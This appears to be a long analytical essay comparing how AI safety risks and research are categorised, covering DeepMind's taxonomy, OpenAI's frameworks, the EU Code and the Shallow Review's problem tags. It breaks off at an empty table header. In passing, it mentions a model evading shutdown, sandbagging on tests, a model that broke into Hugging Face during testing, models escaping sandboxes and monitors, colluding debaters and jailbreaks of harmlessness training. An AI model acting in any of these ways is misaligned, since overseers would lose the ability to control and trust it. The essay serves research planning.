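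OpenAI used to make a similar distinction in its Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should behave. One version listed misaligned goals and execution errors as separate sources of risk. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* dates the latest update to 29 October 2026. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger thezvi reports that the two are now one source, failures originating with the model, and says he would have kept them separate. Merging them avoids having to judge what the model knew, but a developer still has to make that judgement before choosing a repair, since more testing may fix an error but do little about a bad goal.

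### Grouping dangers by their remedies

Shah and colleagues chose these areas because the dangers within each need similar mitigations. Defending against a malicious person requires different work from defending against a malicious model, so they sorted dangers by who, if anyone, has bad intent, rather than under headings such as cyber offence.

Sorting by risk can split up a familiar danger, as Shah and colleagues do with loss of control. The first International AI Safety Report, in 2025, divided loss of control into three kinds. A person might deliberately set an AI system free, a system might escape control without anyone wanting it to, or people might passively let control slip away. Shah and colleagues assign these to misuse, misalignment and structural risk respectively. They expect that stopping someone who wants to free an AI system will have more in common with stopping a terrorist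 who wants its help with a weapon than with stopping a system that escapes by itself. This is a sensible way to plan the work, but a reader worried about loss of control would find it in three places, one of which is outside the paper's scope.

Shah and colleagues also say that the areas are not a categorisation, since they are neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive. For example, a misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help it copy its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to a computer outside the company, which would be both misalignment and misuse. They suggest starting with the mitigations for both areas, and leave any that are specific to the combination for future work.

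This taxonomy is partly a method-based one with risk headings. It groups two dangers together because the same tools work on both, which is sorting by method. But a strict sorting by method would list monitoring only once. Here it appears under both misuse and misalignment, as do limits on access, attempts to break the safeguards, and safety cases. Shah and colleagues describe one test for misaligned models, in which a team prompts or retrains the model to attempt harm, as an extension of the test they use for misuse.

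Structural risks don't meet the paper's own criterion at all. According to Shah and colleagues, each one often needs its own approach, so the area can't be grouped by a shared set of mitigations. It is a leftover category, though a well-defined one. I think it is fairest to say that the paper sorts dangers by adversary and uses the adversary as a guide to methods. The two areas it leaves aside have no adversary, so the guide doesn't apply to them.

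### The reasons for leaving out mistakes

When an AI system makes a mistake, no adversary is searching for a weak point, so Shah and colleagues expect ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, to work about as well on AI mistakes as on human ones. Such practices have already made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely, although Shah and colleagues concede that this is partly because they set a high bar for what counts as severe. They still name four mitigations: making systems more capable, keeping them out of situations with extreme stakes, using "shields" that check whether an action is safe, and releasing systems in stages.

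The comparison with human mistakes is weak because copies of an AI model can all go wrong together. When a tired operator misreads a gauge, operators in other plants are probably reading theirs correctly, but if a thousand plants run the same model, every copy could misread the same unusual signal on the same day. Testing helps only if someone thought to test for that signal.

The argument also assumes that organisations will use the ordinary practices. Zwetsloot and Dafoe discuss a fatal 2018 crash involving a self-driving Uber. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, but investigators found that it had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the brake off because they feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad next to competitors' cars, and because they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive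 who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit.

One death is far below what Shah and colleagues mean by severe harm, and they give a self-driving car crash as an example that doesn't qualify. But the same pressures could apply where the stakes are higher. Keeping AI out of extreme situations depends on restraint, which might fail. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote Bob Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, who thought the United States would pursue autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did and gained an advantage from operating at machine speed. If he is right, the case for setting mistakes aside depends on competitive pressure staying low. That pressure is structural, and Shah and colleagues set structural risks aside too.

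### The reasons for leaving out structural risks

Besides noting that structural risks need bespoke approaches, Shah and colleagues point out that an AI developer can do less about them, because they often call for new norms or institutions. This is a good reason for a company to leave them out of its technical plan, but it has no bearing on how large the danger is. Shah and colleagues don't suggest otherwise, and they call governance "equally if not more important" than the technical work. Allan Dafoe, who helped make the case for a structural category in 2019, is a coauthor of the paper.

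The claim that each risk needs a separate approach is only partly convincing. In 2019 Zwetsloot and Dafoe listed what collective norms generally require:

- an agreed definition of the problem
- consensus on where to draw the lines
- technical means of monitoring those lines
- the political means to punish anyone who crosses them

Agreements on autonomous weapons and on testing before release would differ in their details, but people negotiating either would need all four, the third of which is a job for engineers. Shah and colleagues also accept that some of their own research would help, because a government can regulate what models are trained to do only if developers know how to train them towards a chosen target.

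Another problem with DeepMind's definition is that it excludes any harm that a single change would have prevented. Switching the Uber's emergency brake back on would have prevented the crash, so the crash isn't structural by that definition, even though Zwetsloot and Dafoe used it to show why structure matters. They had proposed asking about structure for every danger, including ones that look like plain accidents. DeepMind makes structure a fourth category, so the question applies only to harms that can't be traced to a cause in the other three.

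### Harms without a culprit

Some harms have no culprit. Nuclear deterrence depends on each side being able to strike back after an attack. If AI made it much easier to track missiles and submarines, a government might fear losing that ability and escalate early in a crisis, even if it only wanted to defend itself. The resulting war might involve no AI weapons. Zwetsloot and Dafoe say it remains to be seen how plausible this is, but they also give more everyday examples of harm without a culprit, such as markets that tip towards monopoly because AI favours large firms, and privacy that erodes because collecting and selling data becomes easier.

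Headings such as misuse and misalignment prompt people to ask who caused a harm. For structural risks, that question has no useful answer, and a company will find few safeguards against them that it can install. These risks are therefore likely to end up in a broad last category or be dropped when someone narrows the scope. A risk-based taxonomy can name them, as DeepMind's does, but it tends to hide how different they are from each other and who should work on which.

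### The International AI Safety Report and the EU Code

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, which resemble the categories in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's list. The malfunctions category is useful because it is easier to apply than DeepMind's categories. A loss of control counts as a malfunction whether or not the system knew what it was doing, so researchers can classify it without settling that question.

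The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which sets out how developers can meet their duties under the EU AI Act, divides the subject differently. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet the Code and a Californian law and published in May 2026, covers four risks: cyber offence, CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) threats, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. These headings mostly name kinds of harm, regardless of intent. The CBRN heading, for example, covers both attacks and accidents, which DeepMind would split into at least two areas.

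The two lists also use "systemic" differently. In the International Report, systemic risks include effects on the labour market. Under the EU rules, the term covers severe dangers from the most capable models, such as large cyberattacks. Someone who compared the two documents by searching for "systemic risk" would match passages about different kinds of risk.

The differences are easier to see with a few invented cases:

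| Case | DeepMind | International Report 2026 | EU Code, as OpenAI applies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A criminal uses a model to attack a hospital's computers | Misuse | Malicious use | Cyber offence |
| A model knowingly evades its developer's attempts to shut it down | Misalignment | Malfunctions | Loss of control |
| A party uses a model to deceive voters on a huge scale | Misuse | Malicious use | Harmful manipulation |
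| Many firms automate at once and wages collapse | Structural risks | Systemic risks | No obvious heading |

The first two columns agree fairly well except in how they treat mistakes. The third is more useful to a regulator, since an official can find an expert on chemical weapons more easily than an expert on "misuse". But harm that spreads slowly through an economy doesn't fit any of the four columns. OpenAI's definition of systemic risk, for example, includes a model contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage "arising from a single incident", which wouldn't cover a collapse in wages.

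### How OpenAI admits a risk, and what happened to persuasion

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is unusual in giving rules for which dangers get a heading. OpenAI tracks a capability if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

1. Plausible: there is an identifiable causal path from the capability to severe harm.
2. Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
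3. Severe: the harm could mean death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.
4. Net new: people could not already do the same thing, at that scale or cost, with the tools of about 2021.
5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or have no feasible way of repairing it.

Three areas passed: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI put five more on a second list of "Research Categories", including sandbagging and a model's ability to replicate itself and resist shutdown. It promises to develop better tests for these five and clearer accounts of how they would lead to harm.

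An earlier version also tracked persuasion, which OpenAI removed in April 2025 without moving it to the second list. OpenAI said that persuasion risks did not fit its criteria, without naming measurability or any other criterion, and pointed to its definition of severe harm. It also argued that many of these problems need systemic or societal solutions. I suspect the fifth criterion would also have been a problem, since a campaign that slowly makes voters distrust every news source does damage that is neither sudden nor clearly permanent.

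OpenAI kept working on persuasion. In its summary of the changes, it said it would handle the risk through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of influence operations. Persuasion was therefore partly hidden but not necessarily neglected, although OpenAI no longer set a level of persuasion risk at which it would hold back a release. Fortune (2025) reported that the revised framework divided safety experts, some of whom praised its clearer risk categories. The blogger thezvi objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that "key risk areas are being downgraded and excluded".

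A year later OpenAI included manipulation again because the regulations listed it. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* gives three tiers of capability, with examples, for each of the other three risks. Manipulation gets only a short passage, in which OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" and suggests that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. OpenAI estimates the severity and probability of the other risks, but says it is still in the early stages of working out how to assess this one. The return of manipulation is a point in favour of legal lists of risks, although the list did not provide a way to measure it.

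When OpenAI (2026) announced the Governance Framework, it said the older *Preparedness Framework* "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. The second version of the older framework, from April 2025, is still in force, and OpenAI linked to its announcement of that version when it placed Astra at the Critical level in September 2026. OpenAI had expected to update the document before any model reached that level. In August, it said it was rewriting the rules. Most of them date from December 2023, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

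### Risks that no test measures

The measurability criterion makes good sense for OpenAI, because a company can't promise to act at a threshold if it can't tell when a model has crossed it. But the criterion could mislead everyone else. The dangers that scientists understand least are also the hardest to measure, so a list built this way will tend to favour dangers that researchers already know how to test for.

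OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological risks to the second list, explaining that fissile material is hard to get and that much of the necessary expertise is classified, so nobody can fully study the problem outside a classified setting. A reader who saw only the three tracked headings might wrongly conclude that nuclear weapons are a minor danger.

The second list is a decent answer to this problem because it lets a company admit that a danger is real before it has a test for it. But the commitments attached to it are weaker. If research shows that a model could replicate itself and resist shutdown, OpenAI's stated response is to move that capability to the first list and decide on safeguards later.

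Tests can also give false comfort about the dangers that have headings. Sandbagging is on the second list because a model that deliberately does badly on tests would make every other measurement unreliable, and OpenAI proposes assuming the worst plausible score when it can't rule out sandbagging. People can also misjudge a model. According to Constantin, OpenAI had not been running its monitoring on the model that broke into the AI company Hugging Face during testing, because it had underestimated what the model could do.

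### Causes that several dangers share

Misalignment isn't a tracked category for OpenAI, because the categories name capabilities and misalignment is a way in which a capability could turn into harm. A misaligned model might attack computers, help make a pathogen or sabotage AI research. OpenAI does consider this, and its framework sets out separate safeguards against malicious users and misaligned models. But ailabwatch, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, pointed out that only the cyber category triggers the safeguards against misalignment. (The entry for long-range autonomy on the second list also calls for a report on them once a model reaches High in any tracked category, so the gap is a little smaller than that suggests.)

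In the cyber row, OpenAI notes that a model with strong hacking skills and enough autonomy could get around sandboxes and monitors, and so compromise the company's ability to track and reduce all other risks. This warning applies to every row in the table, so a single row is the wrong place for it. A biologist who turned straight to the section on pathogens would miss it.

In September 2026 OpenAI published a separate document on misalignment. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* covers how the company tracks, investigates and discloses misaligned behaviour, and came with six reports on cases from the previous six months. Information about misalignment is now much easier to find, but someone who wants the whole picture has to combine a list of capabilities, a list of legal risks and a list of incidents.

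Competition is another shared cause. Shah and colleagues mention that if one developer builds good defences against misuse and another doesn't, an attacker can switch to the less secure system. The first developer's safeguards may work as planned and still not prevent the attack. A table of dangers and safeguards would show those safeguards as a success under misuse, but list the reason the attack wasn't prevented under structural risks.

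### Research that belongs to no one danger

Some safety research isn't aimed at a particular danger. Shah and colleagues call three examples "enablers": interpretability, the study of how models can represent their own uncertainty, and safer design patterns, which make a system easier to control but worse in some other respects. Developers can use a model's uncertainty estimates to help choose what to train it on next, and a monitor can use them to help determine when to run a more resource-intensive check.

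The paper discusses all of these in its chapter on misalignment, even though monitors for misuse can also use a model's internal activations, as a deception probe does. It also describes interpretability as too undeveloped to have delivered its main uses in alignment, and as needing investment in "basic science". Researchers doing basic science can't be very confident about which danger their work will help with.

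Work that is further from application is even harder to fit into a plan sorted by risk. Shah and colleagues consider agent foundations, the science of deep learning and formal methods worth funding as longer-term bets, but leave them out of the main plan because they want techniques that developers could add to current systems at short notice. They also put off addressing some dangers until there is more evidence, including superintelligence and the possibility that a model's goals drift as it reasons. In 2025 they judged that the abilities behind such drift were still some way off. Someone will need to check that judgement again as models improve.

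A funder who sorted applications only by risk would put all this research at a disadvantage. Hendrycks and Mazeika object to demanding a direct link between each project and a particular failure, and their objection applies fully here. The funder could add a heading for general science, which is roughly what DeepMind's "enablers" is, but the entries under that heading are methods.

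## The case for recording method and risk together

A funder can label each project with both its method and the risk it addresses, rather than choosing one. A deception probe, for example, would then count as both interpretability and misalignment research.

Labeling research by both method and danger also produces a table, with methods down the side and dangers across the top. Each row shows every danger that one technique might help with, so an anomaly detector no longer needs four or five separate entries. Each column shows every technique that might help with one danger, and an empty column means that no work on the list addresses that danger.

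Arb Research admitted in the *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* that much of "the juiciest work" had ended up in the miscellaneous category, and wondered whether a tree was the wrong structure for the field. In the comments, a reader asked for a one-screen summary, perhaps a table with the core alignment problems along one side.

### Thirteen problems and 128 tags

The 2025 edition of the Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety still arranges research agendas in a tree, but Arb Research also tagged them with the problems they might help to solve. The review's *Orthodox Problems* web page (2025) lists 13 problems and the number of agendas for each.

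The problems come from *A list of core AI safety problems and how I hope to solve them* (2023), by a researcher known as davidad. He wrote it to explain how his programme, Safeguarded AI, would deal with each problem if the programme proved feasible. The programme would keep a powerful AI system inside a sealed computing environment, and people would use only the system's plans that come with a proof that they meet a formal safety specification. Several problems refer to a "pivotal process", which here means a course of action big enough to prevent an AI catastrophe.

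| No. | Problem | Agendas | davidad's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Human values are fragile and hard to specify | 24 | Specify only the absence of catastrophe and a few limited tasks |
| 2 | AI systems have reasons to resist correction and shutdown | 6 | Build in a shutdown timer instead of a button |
| 3 | A pivotal process requires dangerous capabilities | 1 | Negotiate its aims internationally and control computing hardware |
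| 4 | Goals learned in training may not carry over to new situations | 29 | Prove limits on how likely failure is |
| 5 | Almost any goal gives a system reasons to seek power | 8 | Set bounded tasks and penalise departures from the status quo |
| 6 | A pivotal process probably needs plans too complex to understand | 0 | Have people check the specification and software check the plan |
| 7 | A superintelligence can fool human supervisors | 26 | Audit specifications instead of relying on feedback about plans |
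| 8 | A superintelligence can hack software supervisors | 13 | Formally verify the computing environment |
| 9 | Humans can't be full parties to a bargain over values between superintelligences | 3 | Stay out of such bargains and keep the system boxed in |
| 10 | Humanlike minds are not necessarily safe | 3 | Don't rely on humanlike minds |
| 11 | Someone else will deploy an unsafe superintelligence first | 3 | Limit computing power worldwide and monitor it |
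| 12 | A boxed-in system might find a way out | 8 | Limit the complexity of its plans and control physical access |
| 13 | A pivotal process should be fair to everyone | 4 | Bargain over the specification with all stakeholders |

Three problems account for 79 of the 128 tags, or 62 percent: goals that don't carry over, systems that fool their supervisors, and values that are hard to specify. The five least-tagged problems have only ten tags between them. Bargains between superintelligences, humanlike minds, and somebody else deploying first have three each, dangerous capabilities have one, and incomprehensible plans have none.

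These counts are column totals. Write $T_{ij} = 1$ if agenda $i$ carries the tag for problem $j$, and $T_{ij} = 0$ if it doesn't. The number of agendas for a problem is

$$n_j = \sum_i T_{ij}$$

A table of roughly 70 agendas and 13 problems has about 910 cells, and the 128 tags fill about 14 percent of them. A single empty cell is therefore normal. For example, sparse coding isn't expected to make international negotiations fairer. A nearly empty column is more surprising, since an even spread would give each problem about ten tags.

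### What a nearly empty column means

In the same post, davidad proposed a way to check incomprehensible plans, which look like the clearest gap in the table. Because requirements are usually much simpler than blueprints, people would check the specification, and verified software would check that the plan satisfies it. The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* lists a very similar agenda, "Guaranteed-Safe AI", with five outputs, in which AI systems produce work that they can guarantee complies with a formal specification. Debate, with six outputs, also aims to help people judge claims that they couldn't check alone.

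Either agenda could reasonably have carried the tag, and one extra tag would have removed the most striking gap in the table. According to the Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Methodology*, the tags are the team's "best guess" about which problems an agenda would affect if it succeeded. I think the zero is more likely due to a tagging error or a very strict judgement than to nobody working on the problem.

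A column can have several entries even if the problem it covers still lacks a working method. For example, one commenter doubted that software could check davidad's plans, because the model of the world would be too large. Davidad agreed that existing methods probably wouldn't scale well, and said that building a good framework for modelling the world was the hard part.

The low counts for dangerous capabilities and for somebody else deploying first have a different explanation. davidad's answers to both are mostly political, including international negotiation and worldwide limits on computing power. Arb Research leaves policy out of its review, so it would have found few agendas here however many people were working on the problem. (Whether research can solve such problems at all is a separate matter.)

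Other columns are thin because few researchers accept the problem as davidad frames it. Only someone who expects several superintelligences to settle their differences by agreeing on shared goals has a reason to study the human side of that bargain over values. The warning about humanlike minds applies mainly to people who hope to make AI safe by making it resemble us, and davidad's answer, which is not to do that, needs no further papers.

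A table that records both method and risk would be more useful if its makers gave a reason for each column with few entries, such as "no method", "outside our scope", "we doubt this is a problem" or "not checked". Giving reasons takes more work than leaving them out, but a funder would respond differently to each one.

### One school's columns

The website calls the 13 problems "noncanonical" and attributes them to one "orthodox" view of the field. Eight of the 13, in davidad's wording, mention superintelligence or a pivotal process. A researcher worried that many ordinary systems will gradually take over people's jobs would choose different columns and find different gaps.

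The website also narrowed one problem when it adapted the list. In davidad's version of problem 11, someone else may deploy an unsafe superintelligence, "possibly by stealing it from you", and he told a commenter that misuse of superintelligence belongs there too. The website's description covers only competitive pressure, so the column's total can't show how much work addresses theft or misuse.

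Rows can also mislead. The 2024 review lists "none" for the orthodox problems that evaluations could help with, and calls evaluations a barometer. A table that counted only direct help would leave the evaluations row blank, even though developers and regulators need to know what models can do before they can choose safeguards.

### Critch's scores

In 2020, Andrew Critch published a table of ten research areas with scores out of ten. He wanted to help researchers choose work that would contribute to existential safety, meaning the prevention of AI risks as serious as human extinction. He scored each area for its helpfulness to that goal, its educational value, and how neglected it was in 2015 and 2020 and would be in 2030. Seven of the ten rows, without the educational scores, are:

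| Research area | Helpfulness | Neglect, 2015 | Neglect, 2020 | Neglect, 2030 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness to unfamiliar inputs | 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Preference learning | 1 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | 2 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Agent foundations | 3 | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Computational social choice | 7 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Interpretability | 8 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Accountability | 8 | 8 | 7 | 5 |

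Critch called the scores "entirely subjective", but he explained them area by area. He thought technical researchers could contribute most by preparing for what he called governance demands, such as public pressure for AI to be fair or controllable. Lawmakers can more easily require something once researchers have shown it's feasible. This is why accountability, interpretability and computational social choice (the study of algorithms for making group decisions) scored well. Preference learning, which teaches a system what people want, scored badly because companies already had commercial reasons to develop it.

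Critch's neglect scores reflect more than the size of a field. He gave human-robot interaction 5, 4 and 3 because he wanted much of AI research to move into it. He said he would have given it something like 4, 3 and 2 if he had judged it by absolute size.

His forecasts for 2030 look fairly good so far where the *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* allows a comparison. He predicted that interpretability would become much less neglected, and the review lists 44 outputs for sparse coding and 33 for reverse engineering, both interpretability agendas. Preference learning has also gone as he expected, since the 500 or more people working on iterative alignment rely heavily on human preferences. He expected agent foundations to stay neglected, and it has only ten outputs.

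The other forecasts are harder to check. The review lists 12 outputs on theory and 12 on tools for aligning multiple AI systems, but these cover only a small part of multi-agent reinforcement learning. The review excludes policy, so it provides little evidence about accountability. Its counts come from a single year of safety research and measure output, whereas Critch was comparing each field with the attention he thought it deserved.

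He also labelled each area by the simplest arrangement of people and AI systems it applies to, such as one person with one system. His ten areas cover five of the six arrangements he named. The missing one is one person with several AI systems, which is now a common way to write software. Readers could have found that gap in 2020 by comparing the two lists, which supports recording more than one label.

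### When a method makes another danger worse

Critch's scale had no negative numbers, although his argument required them. He wrote that progress in alignment speeds up the release of powerful systems and leaves less time to agree on treaties governing them. If he's right, some alignment work could increase existential risk. Readers can't tell from his score of 1 for preference learning whether he considered it nearly useless or possibly harmful.

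*Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) makes the related argument that alignment could make misuse easier. A misaligned AGI might seize power because power is useful for almost any goal, but an aligned one does what its operators want, and they might want to seize power. To carry out a long plan with an AI system, they need it to follow their instructions reliably, which alignment research helps it do.

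The definition of alignment alone doesn't imply that reducing misalignment makes misuse easier. If a system served the goals of everyone whose interests matter morally, its users would have no one to exploit. A system that keeps its operators' earlier goals is also harder to misuse than one that adopts whatever they want now, though it may become misaligned as their goals change. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung conclude that some research could reduce one danger without increasing the other, and they then examine techniques that developers use in practice.

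In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs and developers train the model to produce more like the ones rated highly. Companies use this to make models helpful, honest and harmless. But a helpful and honest model also gives better answers to dangerous questions, which makes it much more useful to an attacker than a model that never learned to be helpful. Harmlessness training is supposed to stop the model from answering these questions, but users find prompts that get around it, and a little further training can undo it.

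Representation engineering raises a similar problem. Developers find patterns in a model's internal activations that correspond to a trait such as honesty, then change them to alter the model's behaviour. The same procedure can make the model less honest. For now, this requires access to the model's internals, so the people who could misuse it are mainly developers, thieves who steal a model's weights and anyone who downloads public weights.

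The expected effects on the two dangers would look like this in a table:

| Measure | Takeover by a misaligned system | Misuse by people |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | Lower, if it works | Plausibly higher |
| Representation engineering | Lower, if it works | Plausibly higher |
| Robustness to hostile prompts | Possibly higher if the model's goals were badly chosen | Lower |
| Less competition between developers | Lower | Lower |
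| Publishing a powerful model's weights | Uncertain | Uncertain |

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call measures that reduce at least one danger without increasing the other "uniform improvements". They think many governance measures qualify, including outside risk assessments before release and clearer liability for harm, so they would put more weight on governance than on narrow technical work. They accept that some policies, such as more public money for alignment research, involve the same tradeoff between the two dangers.

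The argument has limits. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung examine only a few techniques and describe the matter as "necessarily speculative". They ask how much each technique increases the danger of misuse but don't estimate it, so the table can show only whether a technique raises or lowers that danger, not by how much. They also compare aligned systems with systems that have had hardly any alignment training, but companies would train their products to follow instructions anyway, because customers pay for that. One more safety researcher might therefore add very little to the danger of misuse, even if instruction-following as a whole adds a lot.

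Still, a table should leave room for harmful effects. Arb Research's tags record only possible help. If cells could hold $-1$ as well as $0$ and $1$, simply adding them up would be misleading, because one helpful agenda and one harmful one would give the same total as no research at all. Counting help and harm separately would solve this.

### Existing tables of safeguards and dangers

The MIT AI Risk Repository has the material for a much larger table. According to ITPro's *MIT just launched a new database tracking the biggest AI risks*, it opened with more than 700 risks from 43 existing frameworks, and one of its leaders said it was partly meant to find gaps in current approaches. The Repository sorts risks by domain and by cause, with causal labels for whether a person or an AI system is responsible, whether the harm is intentional, and when it occurs.

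In December 2025, Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues published a companion list of 831 mitigations, *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations*, drawn from 13 documents. They sorted the mitigations into four categories: governance and oversight, technical and security, operational process, and transparency and accountability. They also tried other groupings, including by risk, but found that a mixture of life-cycle stages and technical or social measures accommodated the most mitigations.

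Seven of the 13 documents explicitly pair mitigations with risks. One links a system for validating alignment to the danger of AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones. Two documents pair them implicitly, and four don't pair them at all. The seven documents with explicit pairings supplied 539 of the 831 mitigations, so material for a joint table isn't scarce. But the documents use inconsistent terms and classifications, and Saeri and colleagues call mapping mitigations to risks a "critical next step". They had produced a list of mitigations to go with the list of risks, but had not yet linked the two.

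Their coverage figures show how much a count depends on its sources. Testing and auditing accounts for 127 mitigations, or 15 percent, while model alignment has nine, or 1 percent. Yet iterative alignment alone employs hundreds of people. The 13 documents are mostly guidance for organisations on managing AI, so work they rarely mention may still be common in laboratories. Saeri and colleagues similarly say that further work should find out whether the rarely mentioned mitigations are actually neglected.

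In a pilot, other MIT researchers mapped more than 950 governance documents to several taxonomies, including one of risks (Mylius, Slattery and colleagues, 2025, *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*). A lawmaker could use the mapping to look for risks that few rules mention, but it wouldn't show whether a safeguard exists or works.

The table in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, which Dung wrote with Florian Mai, is much smaller but deals with how safeguards fail. It crosses seven alignment techniques with seven conditions that could make a technique fail. RLHF, feedback from AI systems and weak-to-strong generalisation (in which a weaker system supervises a stronger one) share five of these:

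- AI capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly
- a model becomes deceptive early in its development
- narrow training causes broad misbehaviour
- checking a task is not much easier than doing it
- a model generalises from its alignment training in a dangerous way

Debate and representation engineering can partly cover each other's weaknesses. A model that became deceptive early might trick people who use representation engineering, but debate may expose it. Two debaters could collude against the human judge, a problem that doesn't arise with representation engineering. Dung and Mai suggest more research on combining the two methods, though both could fail if alignment training generalises dangerously.

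The Shallow Review website's page on steering, *Inference-time* (2025), labels the work "average case", which suggests that it isn't built for the worst case. A column full of average-case techniques would offer little reassurance about a system that was trying hard to deceive people.

### Headings that nobody thought of

The main objection to these tables is that they can only combine headings their makers already had. Adding methods to davidad's list creates hundreds of new cells but doesn't identify any new dangers. If a problem is missing from both lists, the table won't show it as a gap.

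Critch deliberately limited his table to areas where groups were already publishing, and it has no row for evaluations. Five years later, the *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* listed 34 outputs on capability evaluations and 57 on deliberate attacks against models. Critch made no forecast about the growth of evaluations, so that growth can't be used to judge the accuracy of his forecasts.

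Emergent misalignment is a similar case. Researchers discovered it after training a model to write insecure code, and the review now lists 17 outputs on the subject. They could file the discovery under davidad's fourth problem, goals that don't carry over, but they wouldn't have known from that heading to try insecure code.

Sometimes a problem has no obvious column. A commenter saw no answer in davidad's post to a catastrophe in which "AI-powered memetic warfare makes all humans effectively insane", meaning that AI-generated arguments and ideas wreck people's ability to think, and asked him about it. davidad replied that his restrictions on plans would deal with the accidental version and that the deliberate version counted as misuse, under problem 11. Someone who feared this outcome would have to know about that reply to find the right column, and the website's version of problem 11 no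 longer covers misuse.

Defenders can fairly reply that a table is easy to extend, and that gathering risks from 43 frameworks leaves fewer gaps than relying on one person's list. The larger collection still contains only risks that somebody has written down, but its makers can show which items don't fit their headings. Saeri and colleagues couldn't classify 16 of their 831 mitigations, including "safety culture" and "avoiding hype", and printed all 16 in an appendix. They suggest that researchers study organisational conditions such as safety culture, which reduce risk but are hard to list as separate actions.

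## The case for settling what counts as safety before sorting it

Extending a table helps only with problems that somebody already counts as AI safety. Suppose scheduling software cuts a warehouse worker's shifts, and nobody at the company can explain or reverse the decision. The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025*, which sorts mostly by method, would leave out research on this case because the review covers work meant to prevent large harms. Google DeepMind's plan, which sorts by risk, would also leave it out because the plan covers only harm severe enough to affect humanity as a whole. Combining the two lists wouldn't help, because both teams set a scope that excludes the case before they chose any headings.

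Some researchers therefore want to settle the boundary of the field first. Their diagnosis fits these two lists well, but not every list has the same boundary. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, for example, includes effects on the labour market. The boundary can also depend on the choice of search terms. Arb Research's keyword search would miss many people who study the same harm but call their work ethics.

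### A definition based on harm

In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) defend a wide boundary for the field, which they call the Safety Conception. Under it, a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems, regardless of how large the harm is, when it would happen or what method the researchers use.

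Many researchers would probably agree with this, but Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that they often don't apply it. Their examples include the Wikipedia article on AI safety, which defines the field as preventing accidents, misuse and other harmful consequences, then adds that the field is particularly concerned with existential risk.

They reject two narrower definitions. Under the "Catastrophic Conception", AI safety is only or mainly about catastrophes that future systems might cause. Under the "Engineering Conception", research counts as AI safety if it applies the methods of safety engineering, such as identifying hazards and estimating how likely each one is. The first defines the field by risk and the second by method, so people defining AI safety face the same choice as people sorting its research.

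Harding and Kirk-Giannini object that both definitions exclude work that people in the field treat as central. Most research on interpretability and robustness consists of experiments on existing models and has no special connection to catastrophe. Theoretical work on whether intelligent agents would have reasons to seek power isn't engineering. The Catastrophic Conception also separates problems with a common cause. A language model can produce both hate speech and instructions for a bomb because its training text contained both.

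They also worry about gatekeeping. Two teams could run much the same experiment on a current model, but only one might argue that the results will carry over to more powerful systems. Under the Catastrophic Conception, only that team has done safety research, even though the experiments are equally good. In practice, the researchers who make this argument will be those who already accept the narrow definition.

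Under the Safety Conception, AI safety would include research on bias, misinformation, breaches of privacy, the use of artists' work without consent, and environmental damage. It would also include research on private concentration of power, although Harding and Kirk-Giannini leave to other fields many questions about whether power is legitimate. It is less clear whether the definition covers AI welfare, the interests that AI systems themselves may have, because training a system that can suffer would be a harm from AI development but not one that the system causes. Harding and Kirk-Giannini want researchers on social and catastrophic harms to publish in the same venues, and they think companies shouldn't have separate "ethics" and "safety" teams.

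Even this definition excludes research on how AI could help people flourish, for instance through new forms of political representation, and work whose main aim is justice for people whom AI has already harmed. Research that stops the scheduling software from making bad decisions would count as safety, but research on giving the warehouse worker an explanation and a way to challenge the decision might not, because it doesn't necessarily aim to reduce future harm. Harding and Kirk-Giannini allow a project to belong to several fields, but a search for omissions based on their definition could still miss this part of her case.

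Their practical argument is weaker than their argument about continuity. They imagine three research communities, one for each definition. In the community with the wide definition, people choose projects solely by how much harm the research can be expected to prevent. In the other two, people do the same but must ignore some of the options. The first community does better, because people who judge merit well make better choices when they can consider every option. But adopting a wide definition doesn't give anyone good judgement, and a funder with a wider remit might choose worse.

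### What the peer-reviewed papers cover

The share of existing research that is about catastrophe is partly an empirical question. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed mainly peer-reviewed papers. They searched two large databases for papers that combined a term for AI or machine learning with a word beginning "safe", "robust" or "align", and narrowed the results with terms for stages of a system's life. The search, completed on 1 November 2023, produced 2,666 papers. They found another 117 through snowball sampling, following citations outwards from 11 starting papers.

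They then removed papers that weren't mainly about AI, gave no clear need for safe AI as a motive, or applied only to one narrow use. That left 383, which they sorted into eight types of risk:

| Type of risk | Papers | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
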